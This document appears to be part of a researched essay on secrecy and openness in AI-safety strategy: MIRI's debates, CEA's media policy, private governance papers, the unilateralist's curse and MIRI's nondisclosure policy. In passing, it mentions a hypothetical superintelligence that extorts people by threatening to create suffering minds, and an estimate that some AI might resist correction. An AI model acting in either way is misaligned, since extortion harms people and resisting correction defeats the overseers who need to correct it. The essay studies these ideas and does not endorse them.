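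missed = a × b / c

where a is the number of errors only the first reader found, b the number only the second found, and c the number both found. Suppose MIRI's staff have a private list of 20 strategic considerations, and outsiders working from public material come up with five, four of them already on the list. (These numbers are invented.) Then a is 16, b is 1 and c is 4, which suggests that four more considerations are missing from both lists. The outsiders added only one item, but they also gave MIRI a reason to keep looking.

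The formula assumes that the two readers work independently. Another commenter quoted a 1997 software paper by Hatton, which cites an experiment where programmers working separately tended to make some of the same mistakes. Less Wrong readers who had learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky would presumably share some of his blind spots, so the estimate would be too low. Hatton still concluded that several separately written versions of a program were better than one very good version. But MIRI would get the benefit only if somebody who knew the private list read what the outsiders wrote.

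Muehlhauser did not want every subject discussed openly. Dai had argued that an almost-Friendly AI might be worse than an indifferent one, because a small error in good goals could produce terrible ones. Muehlhauser could easily see this being among the questions that were "unwise to discuss in great detail in public", although Dai had just outlined it on a public forum. They disagreed more deeply over whether MIRI should promote technical work at all, and Muehlhauser passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them talk about it when Dai was in town. Dai agreed but warned that Yudkowsky was much better at arguing in real time, whereas Dai did better in writing, where he could take his time. Muehlhauser's 2011 comparison had left out this drawback of expert conversation. The third commenter asked for a written summary of the meeting.

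### The quick post

Muehlhauser then proposed an experiment. He said that a careful analysis took a long time to write, but that a rough sketch was often enough to start "some productive debate" on Less Wrong. He planned to post his "quick and dirty" thoughts on intelligence amplification and Friendly AI within a few days and "see what comes of it".

The post is about 900 words long, apart from its notes, and is formally part of the 2012 series. In it, Muehlhauser asked whether making people smarter would improve the chances of Friendly AI. He doubted that building it would take a large team with IQs above 200, which would mean intelligence amplification had to come first. He guessed that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could do it in 50 to 150 years if they weren't racing anyone, and that they were more likely to lack philosophical skill than intelligence. He gave more weight to the effect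 on the economy. Smarter people would speed up growth and science in general, and he leaned "(sadly)" towards thinking that a world with slower growth had a better chance of Friendly AI.

The post has 26 comments, some of which may have arrived after Muehlhauser judged the result. The first commenter improves on his question by proposing to compare how often each kind of team would wrongly think it had built a Friendly AI, since there might be no second attempt. Another argues at length that human-level AI was only about a decade away given reasonable funding, so by Muehlhauser's own estimate MIRI was on "the entirely wrong track". This commenter refused to donate to MIRI, but had also refused before the post. Only one comment discusses economic growth at any length, though Muehlhauser had called it a dominant consideration.

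Four comments are about a side remark that atheism increases with IQ above 140. One reader couldn't find this claim in the article Muehlhauser had linked, and Muehlhauser conceded that the study only compared more prestigious scientists with less prestigious ones. He explained that his draft had opened with a large section warning that the analysis was quick and dirty, but he had cut it after feedback, leaving only a sentence near the top. Readers therefore held the post to a higher standard than he had intended.

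Muehlhauser wrote in the thread that the experiment "seems to have failed". He gave no reason, and the only criterion he had set beforehand was productive debate. The number of comments can't have been the problem, since the carefully referenced timeline had drawn 28. He may have been disappointed in their quality, which was certainly uneven. But three of the people best able to improve the text, Dai, Shulman and Yudkowsky, had already given feedback before he posted it. In 2011 Muehlhauser had feared a penalty for sounding crazy, but the replies show little sign of one, even though he had said publicly that slower economic growth might be better for the world.

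He could not have learned much from one post in any case. Suppose one quick post in five starts a debate worth having (again an invented figure). A single post would then fail 80% of the time, and ten in a row would all fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If each post takes an afternoon, one success in five might still be worth the time. Dai had also asked for a community, which would take many posts and probably years to form.

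The third commenter was sorry about the result but had found the post useful. Another reader mentioned a doctoral thesis proposal on moral enhancement as a different route to safe AI. Muehlhauser asked to see and discuss it, and the reader emailed it to him.

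## The Centre for Effective Altruism's retreat from mass media, 2017

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) explained why it had largely stopped seeking newspaper coverage, which reaches people well beyond the forum readers who saw Muehlhauser's posts. CEA is a nonprofit that supports effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. AI risk is one of the movement's main causes. *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023) notes that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, has ranked AI and other existential risks as the world's most pressing problems since 2016.

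### How a message loses its qualifications

*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) set out CEA's reasoning. It begins with the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and the last one announces something different. Written notes would preserve the message better, and a forwarded email would preserve it exactly.

CEA's problem was that the ideas of effective altruism depend on one another and carry many qualifications, which don't fit in a short format. Somebody has to cut them before the message goes out, so even people who hear the message correctly come away with a different idea. One version that came back to CEA was that effective altruists care only about projects tested in randomised trials. Vaughan thought better wording could prevent some of this, but probably not all of it.

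He judges a channel by four components, and his extreme cases are a heated political argument on Twitter and a long personal conversation.

| Component | Argument on Twitter | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: how many ideas fit | Very few | Many |
| Depth: how much nuance each can have | Little, because of the character limit | A great deal |
| Environment: whether listeners are ready to change their minds | Poor, because the subject is politics | Good, because people meet face to face |
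| Feedback: whether the speaker can adjust the message | Little that is useful | The speaker can turn to whatever the listener has misunderstood |

Feedback matters most when an idea is many steps away from what the listener already knows, because a speaker who can't see the listener has to guess where to begin.

### Earning to give in the newspapers

Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Whether this does more good than working for a charity depends on who would otherwise take each job, what the person is unusually good at, and what skills and contacts the job would provide for later. The advice seems to ignore any harm a bank does if it leaves out who else would take the job, and it becomes advice for everybody if it leaves out personal strengths. The press ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." about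 an idea on which one advocate had written a 15-page philosophy paper and another a 100-page thesis.

That headline ran in the *Washington Post* in 2013 and did bring attention. 80,000 Hours counted more than 10,000 visitors to its website in two weeks, though a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer had also sent people there. One of the most common misunderstandings was that 80,000 Hours thought earning to give was usually the best career, when it recommended it only for a fraction of people. The reporter seems to have included this qualification. A comment on Less Wrong, apparently from someone at 80,000 Hours, quoted him on it and complained that all the follow-up articles had missed it.

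Some of the hostile response came from people who understood the argument. David Brooks objected in the *New York Times* that someone who works at a hedge fund to pay for malaria prevention would gradually become "more hedge fund, less malaria". 80,000 Hours agreed that this was a worry but replied that Brooks had no evidence that it outweighed the benefits. Brooks had followed the argument and disliked it, so a more accurate account might not have changed his mind. In *Revisiting EA's media policy*, Arepo (2022) argued more generally that public critics of effective altruism mostly had their facts right, and that CEA's model encouraged people to treat disagreement as a failure to understand.

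Correcting the record was also hard. According to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job*, 80,000 Hours probably gave its regular readers a new misconception by repeating so often that effective altruism was not all about earning to give. People who read about the movement once a year needed the correction but were unlikely to see it.

Vaughan later conceded in a forum comment that some misunderstandings do much less harm than others, a point he had left out. He thought people could safely spread the idea of giving to effective charities, which is close to what most people already believe about charity. Arepo went further and argued that a distorted idea can do good. The animal rights movement altered Singer's original argument, and campaigns to eat less meat dilute the veganism he advocated, but Arepo believed both had helped animals. Sotala (2017), in *An argument for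 broad and inclusive "mindset-focused EA"*, had already proposed offering a simpler version of effective altruism to people committed to other causes, to try to shift the wider culture.

The harm a distorted idea does depends on how people act on it. Someone who wrongly thinks that every altruist should work in finance may still give money to a good charity. A government that hears a warning about AI and concludes only that AI is powerful could do far more harm. The case for fidelity is therefore stronger for AI risk than for Vaughan's main example.

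### The cost of a poor first hearing

Vaughan also relied on an older CEA model. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) describes each person by their awareness (how much they know about a movement) and their inclination (how favourably they feel towards it, or would feel if they knew more). Publicity mainly raises awareness, while what Cotton-Barratt calls advocacy reaches fewer people and improves their inclination.

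If a movement's final size is fixed, publicity is usually better because the movement reaches that size sooner. But the final size may depend on how people regard the movement, and then a bad first impression can lose more people than the publicity gains. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement of 10,000 people is growing by ten a day towards a million. A controversial opportunity would bring in 300 people at once but permanently shrink the pool of interested people by 1%. The opportunity looks good at the movement's current size, where 1% is only 100 people, but it would leave the movement 10,000 people smaller at full size.

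The gain is a month's head start, worth 990,000 ÷ 12, or about 82,500 person-years of work. The loss is 10,000 person-years a year once the movement stops growing, or 200,000 over two decades. The loss exceeds the gain after about eight years at full size. This comparison depends on that 1% staying put off for so long, and Cotton-Barratt had no data on whether people do. He described his separate estimates of what a recruit or a change of opinion is worth as "basically pulled out of my head".

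The same reasoning can compare a widely read article with a small conference. All of the following numbers are invented.

- The article wins 100 people and permanently puts off 300 others who could have been persuaded.
- The conference wins 40 and puts off 2.

By recruits alone, the article is far ahead. But some of those recruits would have joined later anyway, and putting someone off is a loss only if that person would otherwise have joined. Let p be the chance that a persuadable person would later have heard a good explanation and joined. Then the lasting gains are

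article = 100(1 − p) − 300p = 100 − 400p

conference = 40(1 − p) − 2p = 40 − 42p

If p is 50%, the article shrinks the movement by 100 people and the conference grows it by 19. If p is 10%, the article grows it by 60 and the conference by about 36. The article is better whenever p is below about 17%, even though it puts off three people for every one it wins over.

Avoiding the press protects future supporters only if somebody eventually reaches them. In 2025 a CEA staff member was still writing that very few people had heard of effective altruism, and cited a study suggesting that more than five times as many New York University students were sympathetic to it as were both sympathetic and familiar with it. The chance of reaching any given person later therefore looks low, at least over a few years. Cotton-Barratt also accepts that publicity becomes more attractive when early work is worth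 much more than late work, and anyone who expects dangerous AI soon has to assume that most people will not get a second, better explanation in time.

### The same worry about AI

Cotton-Barratt did not draw that conclusion for existential risk. He thought a lack of credible work was limiting attention to the subject, and he recommended projects that showed people could do something about it, even if those projects achieved less immediately. He also thought avoiding opposition was particularly important where success would depend on policy. On this view, people in the field should make a wide appeal after they have credible work to show.

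A commenter on Less Wrong made a similar argument under a post about getting more people to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The commenter warned that clumsy publicity could make the cause look like "a thing that only cranks worry about", and that this could be extremely difficult to undo. The commenter was relieved that most people weren't trying to publicize it, and was happy to leave the job to people like Andrew Critch, who gave talks in person with the backing of an institution. Telling close friends seemed fine to the commenter, who also saw a benefit in AI safety being difficult to learn about, because this kept out people who might exploit the field if it became prestigious.

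The commenter didn't cite either of CEA's models, but the advice to use personal channels and avoid losing goodwill that can't be regained matches them closely. The reply was that too few people were doing any outreach, so having more people do it fairly well might be better than having a few do it very well. The two disagreed less than they had thought, because the post was about outreach to friends and the commenter had been picturing "protests, T-shirts, rallies". Neither had evidence of how strangers would react, and researchers measured reactions to AI risk messages only later.

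### What CEA changed

According to Vaughan, CEA had once made the mass media a key focus. It now preferred books and podcasts, put more effort into conferences and local groups, and tried to establish some of its ideas in universities. This thinking spread to student organisers. A plan for Harvard EA in 2018–19 proposed moving away from the group's introductory events, partly because they were "potentially low fidelity".

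In a 2022 reply to Arepo, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that he believed CEA had tried to minimise media engagement from about 2017 to 2019 and had become much more favourable to it from 2020. He was not speaking for CEA, and he thought Arepo overstated CEA's influence, since the other large organisations in the movement ran their own outreach.

Arepo's main practical objection was that an organisation can restrain only its supporters, so if they stop talking to journalists, critics supply more of the coverage. His most detailed example is a hotel in Blackpool for people working on effective altruist projects, where residents turned an *Economist* reporter away at the door. The resulting article ended with a neighbouring hotelier complaining about the noise. Holly Morgan, who was running retreats there, disputed that CEA was to blame. She had been exhausted, and her wariness came largely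 from her own and her friends' experience with journalists, although she had also passed round some advice from CEA. She didn't know whether letting the reporter in would have produced a kinder article.

A campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists accepted the fidelity model but still thought the movement should be on social media. The campaigner argued that people there would discuss effective altruism anyway, relying on second-hand versions of it, and that an organisation that stayed away could not correct them. This seems right about ideas that are already circulating, but the argument is weaker for an idea that hardly anybody is discussing, because silence may leave it unknown.

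Both sides found support for their views in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, though one scandal isn't enough to tell which was right. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's best-known supporters, and hostile coverage followed. Todd thought a book campaign that summer had made things worse because it left effective altruism fresh in reporters' minds. Arepo thought years of steady, varied coverage would have made FTX a smaller part of what the public knew about the movement.

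Todd also said that in most surveys he had seen, only about 5% of members had joined through the media, although most people who had heard of effective altruism had heard of it that way. He inferred that the media might create "perhaps the majority of haters", and that the movement could keep its media presence small and still gain nearly all its recruits. Arepo replied that any advertisement annoys more people than it wins over, and that people are bad at reporting what first influenced them. He asked whether the haters had ever impeded anything.

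His main complaint was that CEA had followed the model for five years on anecdotal evidence. His own evidence was also anecdotal, and the anecdotes in the discussion conflict. Oliver Habryka wrote that almost everyone he knew who had given such interviews regretted it, because journalists had twisted their words. Sebastian Schwiecker, who runs a German donation charity, had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years and reported only positive experiences, though he thought his subject was an easy one. Another commenter suggested, half joking, that people flip a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request, then compare the resulting articles. Deciding at random would at least separate the effect of talking to a journalist from the effect of the journalist choosing the story.

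CEA has since turned back towards the public. In September 2022 it appointed its first head of communications because nobody had explicit responsibility for communications, according to its *How CEA's communications team is thinking about EA communications at the moment*. In the strategy for 2025 and 2026, its chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar, conceded much of Arepo's case, writing that by failing to speak up "we've let critics define us". They wanted faster growth, though not at any cost, and a wider audience, and they chose to promote effective altruism in general instead of turning CEA into an AI organisation.

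The results so far are modest. In *Building sustainable momentum*, Zach and Oscar (2026) report 15% more social media followers and a campaign of members' personal stories, and they plan to start pitching to journalists. They had hoped to have seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three. They doubt that their work has made a measurable difference to public opinion yet.

CEA has not formally given up the old view. Its *Models of Community Building* lists both models and still gives avoiding the mass media as a lesson of the fidelity model. It also recommends raising awareness mainly among people already well disposed, a refinement that Cotton-Barratt had not explored much. By May 2026, CEA's *Press kit* nevertheless gave journalists the name and address of a media relations manager.

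## Private strategy papers and what an outsider found in them, 2019

In 2019 Wei Dai asked on Less Wrong where people were discussing global coordination on AI. He wrote that many safety researchers had stopped aiming for a complete solution and wanted partial ones that would buy time for the world to coordinate, or that would help only if the world already coordinated better than it did. He wanted to know who was working on the coordination, and thought it might be worth building a forum for it if none existed.

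Most of the replies named organisations. One reader mentioned the previous year's prize for papers on the subject, and Dai asked whether anyone was discussing the papers. The reader said that the winners had talked a little in person, but that people mostly published papers one at a time into "a void where no one builds on each others work".

A source then told Dai that people at places like Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and OpenAI, an AI developer in San Francisco, were having a fair amount of strategic discussion privately in shared Google documents. They would eventually publish some of this work as a paper or a book, often after a long delay, and they kept some of it back for fear of information hazards. In 2011 Dai had wanted the Singularity Institute to write down its reasoning, and by 2019 people were writing down theirs, but not where he could read it.

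### Joining the private discussion or starting another

Dai took this up under the article in which Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson called for more strategy research. Judging by their acknowledgements, they had little access to the private documents either. He saw three possible courses:

- try to get access to the private discussions;
- make those discussions more public, perhaps by starting an open forum for strategy and inviting the researchers to it;
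- start a separate public discussion alongside them.

He guessed that a separate discussion would be best if people, money and information hazards were no obstacle. He argued that different ways of organising research produce different biases, so having several helps avoid blind spots. His examples were Bitcoin and updateless decision theory, which came from informal online forums rather than universities, companies or government institutes. But both are technical inventions, and readers can test a protocol or a decision rule against cases far more easily than a plan for dealing with governments.

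One of the article's three authors agreed with him. This author expected public discussion to bring wider criticism, give outsiders something to learn from, and let people without an affiliation contribute. Dangerous material could go to a private network for sharing drafts. The author thought more strategy research should be public than private, but said they might change their mind drastically if they understood information hazards better. Kristoffersson preferred semi-independent teams that were separate enough to explore different questions but still connected enough to learn from one another. He thought ten people could keep up a lively discussion if they were active and had enough reason to come together.

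Professional strategists seemed to lack that reason. Dai had been posting his own strategic ideas and had heard little from them. He couldn't tell whether they didn't read the forum or didn't feel comfortable discussing strategy in public. Kristoffersson presumed it was a bit of both, and put much of it down to incentives and habit, since people at FHI or OpenAI already had plenty of colleagues who could give quick feedback and felt no pressure to post on Less Wrong. Muehlhauser had made much the same choice in 2011. If convenience explains most of the silence, settling which topics are dangerous would not have brought these people to a public forum.

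### The claim that public strategy work does harm either way

In *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*, a page of his writing on Less Wrong, Kulveit opposed a public discussion altogether. He thought public strategy work had "likely negative expected value" because good work would run into information hazards and bad work would create confusion. He also expected prudent funders not to want a parallel public discussion. He spoke of his own experience with such concerns, and his profile on another forum lists him as a research fellow at FHI, without a start date.

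Rozendal replied that it was "a very strong claim" to say good strategy research always had information hazards, since strategy covers more than how to deal with other agents. As counterexamples, he gave two pieces of public strategy research that he considered good and thought had done more good than harm. One was Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argues that very capable AI may arrive as a collection of services that each do a limited task, rather than as a single agent with its own goals. The other was the paper by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg on the unilateralist's curse.

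The counterexamples refute the word "always", which was Rozendal's and not Kulveit's. An average can be negative even if most good work is harmless. The expected value of publishing a piece of strategy research is roughly

V = g[(1 − h)B − hH] − (1 − g)C

where g is the chance that the piece is good, h the chance that a good piece is hazardous, B the benefit of a good harmless piece, H the net harm of a hazardous one, and C the cost of the confusion that a bad one causes. Suppose that half of all pieces are good, and that B is 10, H is 40 and C is 2 (all invented numbers). The formula then reduces to V = 4 − 25h. If one good piece in ten is hazardous, publishing is worth 1.5 on average. If one in four is, it costs 2.25. The two sides break even at 16%, so Kulveit could have accepted both of Rozendal's examples, and several more like them, without giving up his conclusion. He would still have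 needed some estimate of h, and he didn't offer one.

Kulveit answered differently. He doubted that a public research process could avoid information hazards, but he thought a private process could produce good public results, and he didn't count either example as public in the relevant sense. "Do you see any public discussion leading to CAIS?" he asked, referring to Drexler's report. This narrows the dispute considerably. If researchers work in private and then publish what turns out to be safe, outsiders can read the published conclusions, as they can in most academic fields. But they can't object while the researchers can still easily change their minds, and they never see the work that stays private.

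Two successful reports are also little evidence of how well the private process usually works, because the failures stay private. A reader in the same thread asked what signs of successful private strategy research anyone would expect to see. The reader saw few outliers, and inferred that either nobody was doing the research or it wasn't yielding results. That inference is too quick, since a private plan that prevented something might leave no trace. But outsiders then can't tell a productive private discussion from an idle one.

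Another commenter was "very confused" that anyone wanted this research done in public. The commenter thought strategy research was most likely to increase risks through attention hazards, and so declined to discuss the details in the thread. Kristoffersson replied that the article encouraged researchers to share their ideas only when they saw no information hazard. He conceded that it could be very hard to tell in advance what would lead to harm, and said this was why his organisation, Convergence, was prioritising research on handling such hazards.

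Kulveit's other premise, that bad work creates confusion, is just as true of private work. A mistaken forum post may confuse a few hundred readers, and some of them will probably point out the mistake. A mistaken document circulated among policy researchers has fewer readers, but they may be advising a government or a company.

### What Dai found in the documents

Some time after asking his question, Dai gained access to some of the private documents. He considered them a small but at least somewhat representative sample. What he found worried him, and he added a summary to his original post.

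The documents all seemed to assume that, with a reasonable investment in technical safety, developers could build an artificial general intelligence that was both safe and competitive with systems whose makers ignore safety. On that assumption, the main problem for governance is a "race to the bottom", in which some developers try to get ahead by investing too little in safety. An agreement that everyone invest enough would more or less solve it.

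Technical researchers, by contrast, were discussing the possibility that no feasible amount of spending would produce a system that was both safe and competitive. In that case, an agreement to spend more on safety would not help much. The world would at some point need to stop, limit or slow the development or use of AI, which is much harder for rival companies and governments to agree on.

This looks worse in light of Dai's original question. Many technical researchers were settling for partial solutions, hoping that global coordination would make up the difference, while the governance researchers were planning a milder kind of coordination, expecting technical work to succeed. Each group was apparently counting on the other for the part it found hardest.

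Two readers said Dai's impression seemed right. One had noticed the same thing among governance researchers who weren't much involved in technical work, with Bostrom as an exception. That is some independent support, although neither reader cited any documents.

The main weakness of the evidence is how the papers were selected, not how few there were. Dai gave no figures, but suppose that half of all the private governance papers had questioned the assumption and that he read five chosen at random. The chance that none of the five questioned it would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so he could learn something about the rest from even a handful. But he didn't choose them at random. Somebody gave him access, and if the papers came from a few colleagues who read each other's drafts, all five might reflect little more than one opinion.

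It is also doubtful that secrecy caused the gap. The reader who mentioned Bostrom linked the gap to how much technical work a person did, which suggests ordinary specialisation. Governance researchers could have kept their documents private and still read some of the technical doubts, because Dai was citing a current discussion that he could follow as an outsider. Blaming secrecy would require checking whether published governance papers of the same period shared the assumption, and nobody in the thread made that comparison. Secrecy did clearly delay the correction, because Dai noticed the assumption as soon as he was allowed to read the documents, and other people with technical knowledge could presumably have noticed it earlier.

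The governance researchers may also have known of the doubts and discounted them. One commenter, who claimed a position about midway between Dai's and the typical governance researcher's, guessed that the two sides disagreed on three things: whether the kinds of AI likely to arrive within 25 years would be impossible to align, how plausible the extreme cooperation Dai wanted was, and how much researchers needed to protect their credibility. The commenter's own estimates were about 10% for transformative general AI within 20 years, 6% for a version of it that would resist correction, and 5% for extreme cooperation. Given estimates like these, it is reasonable for many governance researchers to work on more modest agreements, which are more likely to succeed and build credibility for later. The commenter still wished that more people would work on the extreme case. If the researchers reasoned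 this way, the documents reflected a judgement rather than an oversight, but someone who read only the documents couldn't have known that the judgement was disputed.

### Why Dai proposed a private forum

One reader suggested a simple way to close the gap, which was to convince the researchers at OpenAI, FHI and a few other organisations that safe, competitive AI was impossible, and ask them to tell their colleagues in governance.

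Dai doubted that it would be so easy, because technical researchers had reasons not to say how hard the problem looked. He knew of at least one person who had left a safety organisation partly because they had become convinced that the task was too difficult, or at least that the organisation's approach would fail. Another had told him privately that they had little idea how their own research would ever contribute to a safe, competitive AI, and as far as he knew had never published that view. He considered two cases a fair number, since he didn't have many chances to speak privately with such researchers. He thought most of them didn't regard producing evidence of difficulty as part of their job, and that if a few did speak up, governance researchers would probably dismiss them as outliers.

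He therefore proposed "a private forum where these kinds of concerns can be more frankly discussed" and a culture in which people were expected to voice them. He thought this would deal with some of the biases but wasn't sure about the others.

This was a considerable concession from Dai, who had pressed for public explanations since 2011, but it fits what he had found. Both groups were made up of specialists, and bringing them together in private could correct the governance papers without strangers reading them. The case is also weak evidence for opening strategy to people who know little about AI risk. Dai was an outsider only in that nobody had invited him. He already understood the technical doubts, and a reader who didn't would have had no reason to question the assumption he noticed.

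The reader who had suggested the simple remedy replied that Dai's picture was "pretty strongly different" from their own impressions, but dropped the matter because they couldn't settle it without talking about specific people. Shulman had worried in 2011 that staff couldn't be frank about named individuals in published minutes, and the same difficulty ended this discussion on a public forum. A private forum can settle such questions, but only for its members, and whoever decides whom to admit may not think to invite the people most likely to see a mistake that the members share.

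### The unilateralist's curse

Dai's source had mentioned the unilateralist's curse as one of the worries that kept documents private. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe a group whose members each estimate, with some error, whether an action such as publishing would do more good than harm. The most optimistic member decides for all, so the action will happen too often, even if everyone means well and the group's average estimate is correct. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the object's value.

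Suppose that ten people each hold a document whose publication would be harmful, and that each has a 0.1 chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The document gets out with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

although each of the ten is right nine times out of ten. With three people it would be 27%, and with thirty, 96%. This gives a private circle a reason to stay small that has nothing to do with the quality of the people it leaves out. Admitting an eleventh member of the same reliability raises the chance from 65% to 69%.

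If each member has a veto, a harmful document gets out only if all ten mistakenly think it beneficial, which has a probability of one in ten billion. But if each member also has a 0.1 chance of thinking a beneficial document harmful, at least one will veto it 65% of the time. A harmful document gets out at exactly the same rate when any member is free to release it.

A vote does far better than either. If publication needs six votes out of ten, both kinds of mistake become rare.

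| Rule | A harmful document gets out | A beneficial document stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Anyone may veto | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| Six of ten must agree | About 1 in 6,800 | About 1 in 600 |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly recommend that people who could act alone lean towards what the group would decide, for example by talking to the others first or by voting.

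Often there is no vote, and people must choose between something like free release and something like a veto. Let q be the share of documents that are harmful, and let H and B again be the harm of a bad release and the benefit of a good one. Both rules make their typical mistake 65% of the time, so the veto is better when

qH > (1 − q)B

If one document in twenty is harmful, the veto is worth having only if a harmful release does more than 19 times as much harm as a good release does good. That could easily be true of pathogen research. It is harder to believe of most, though perhaps not all, arguments about AI strategy. The inequality omits the fact that the group can lift a veto later, whereas nobody can withdraw a document that people have already read. The benefit given up, B, is then only what is lost by waiting. How much that is depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive, a question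 that some people in 2019 also wanted to keep private.

A participant in Dai's thread on coordination thought waiting might be harmful. They considered the worries about information hazards and the curse legitimate, but pointed out that hazardous ideas were becoming public within a few years anyway. They added that a growing number of organisations were trying to influence AI policy, some perhaps with aims that would make the worst risks harder to reduce, and that whoever spoke first might shape the debate. They therefore thought the field needed to work out quickly how to talk to the public and policymakers.

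All of these figures also assume that the ten people make their mistakes independently, but members of a small circle who read the same documents may well not. If they were always right or wrong together, a harmful document would get out 10% of the time under every rule, and the vote would be no better than one person's opinion. The assumption that Dai found looks like a shared error, if it was an error, and another vote among those who held it wouldn't have exposed it. So the outsider who slightly raises the risk of a leak may also be the person best placed to correct the group. Dai published the assumption but not the documents, and one reader thanked him for making the most useful private information public while revealing little else.

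### A later dispute over s-risks

The curse came up again some years later on the Effective Altruism Forum, in an argument about s-risks, the risks that AI will cause suffering on a vast scale. Some people working on these risks were reluctant to discuss one version in public. They feared that writing about AI systems making threats might give a future superintelligence the idea of extorting people by threatening to create enormous numbers of suffering minds. One forum poster respected the motive but argued that open discussion would do far more good than harm.

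The post makes three arguments. The first is that such threats would be a poor choice because most people wouldn't respond to them. An American president warned that 10⁵⁰ simulated beings would suffer unless he complied would not take the threat seriously, whereas ordinary threats to people's families, careers or physical safety are easier to make and also work on philosophers. The second is that secrecy can't keep the idea from a superintelligence, because it would have read the whole internet and people thought of threatening each other with eternal torment thousands of years ago. The third is that a small closed circle is unlikely to solve such a complex problem, so more people should work on it from different starting points.

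The argument about obviousness seems the best of these, since publishing an idea that any capable system would think of anyway adds little risk. The argument about the president is weaker because it covers only human targets. A future AI system that cared a great deal about simulated minds might respond to the threat that the president would ignore.

A critic replied that these arguments had merit but weren't new, and that there were plausible counterarguments. The critic was unsure whether more openness would help or harm, and recommended keeping roughly the current level of caution. The critic's main objection was that posting a public argument for treating a possible information hazard more casually, with a somewhat attention-grabbing framing, was "likely quite unilateralist". The critic advised people with such doubts to discuss them privately with those who were more worried. If they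 still disagreed, they should find out how opinion was divided and consider whether they were falling victim to the unilateralist's curse. The critic suggested that the author take the post down until they had done this, since publicity is much easier to delay than to undo.

The critic also expected public discussion of such subjects to lean towards too little caution. Arguing about whether an idea is hazardous usually means discussing it, which the most worried people want to avoid, so readers see less of the case for caution. In a separate discussion of openness, another commenter suspected the opposite imbalance. Bostrom's paper on information hazards catalogues the ways information can do harm and expressly leaves the benefits aside, so people may have had a fuller list of reasons for secrecy than for openness. Both could be right if the general case for caution is well known but the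 case against discussing a particular topic stays private.

The s-risk post's author replied that earlier private conversations with "a bunch of people" had produced no argument that changed the author's mind. This only partly meets the critic's advice. The person who most overrates an action is also the least likely to find the objections convincing, so given the curse, one would expect the author to remain unconvinced. It would have been more informative to say how many of those people had wanted the post to stay private, which the author could have done without repeating anything they said. Instead the author invited counterarguments in the comments, where anyone who thought the topic hazardous would have been reluctant to give them.

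## The dispute over secrecy about AI timelines, 2019

AI timelines are estimates of when AI systems of a stated ability will exist. They affect most arguments about secrecy, because keeping a strategy paper private for five years does little harm if dangerous AI is fifty years away but a great deal if it is ten years away. In 2019, members of Less Wrong argued about whether people who expected powerful AI soon should keep their reasons secret too.

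### MIRI's closed research

Several of the arguments had appeared the previous November in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), in which Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because release promised a specific benefit for safety. Computer scientists normally post their papers online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness.

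The policy covered research results, not strategy. Soares feared that an insight into making AI safe might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so users know how large their rounding errors can be. It makes calculations safer but not faster, so its discoverer could publish it without worrying. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like probability theory, publishing them might do harm many years later.

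He also thought this fear was slowing the research. MIRI's researchers tended to avoid ideas whose possible misuse they hadn't yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The only evidence is the researchers' own reports, but this reason for secrecy would hold even if every idea proved harmless, because they could have the idea first and decide later whether to publish it. One reader recalled that MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to disclose logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

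Like Muehlhauser in 2011, Soares thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders wasn't worth the time. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers but deeply misunderstood why it did the research. He concluded that they weren't getting much from his explanations, though their confusion could also have meant that they needed better ones.

He expected the policy to make it substantially harder to find and judge new researchers, get outside criticism and raise money. In *On MIRI's new research directions*, a reader accepted the policy as sensible for research but called it "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field. MIRI had already decided that outreach was no longer its job.

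Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that the decision was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and he was uncertain why. The decision generated very little data about its consequences, because nobody ran the same project openly for comparison and outsiders who hadn't seen the work couldn't diagnose the failure.

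MIRI thought that if existing methods were already close to producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), its theoretical insights would probably come too late to speed up development. Its fear of helping AI developers was therefore strongest if AGI was far away. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. The people Taylor criticised the following year argued nearly the opposite, that AGI was near and that explaining why would bring it nearer.

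### Taylor's charge

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made her case in a post called "The AI Timelines Scam". It begins with an unnamed AI organisation's claim that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. The organisation also claimed that many of its reasons for thinking so were secret because they would help people build AGI sooner. When Taylor described this to a colleague, he called it "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it.

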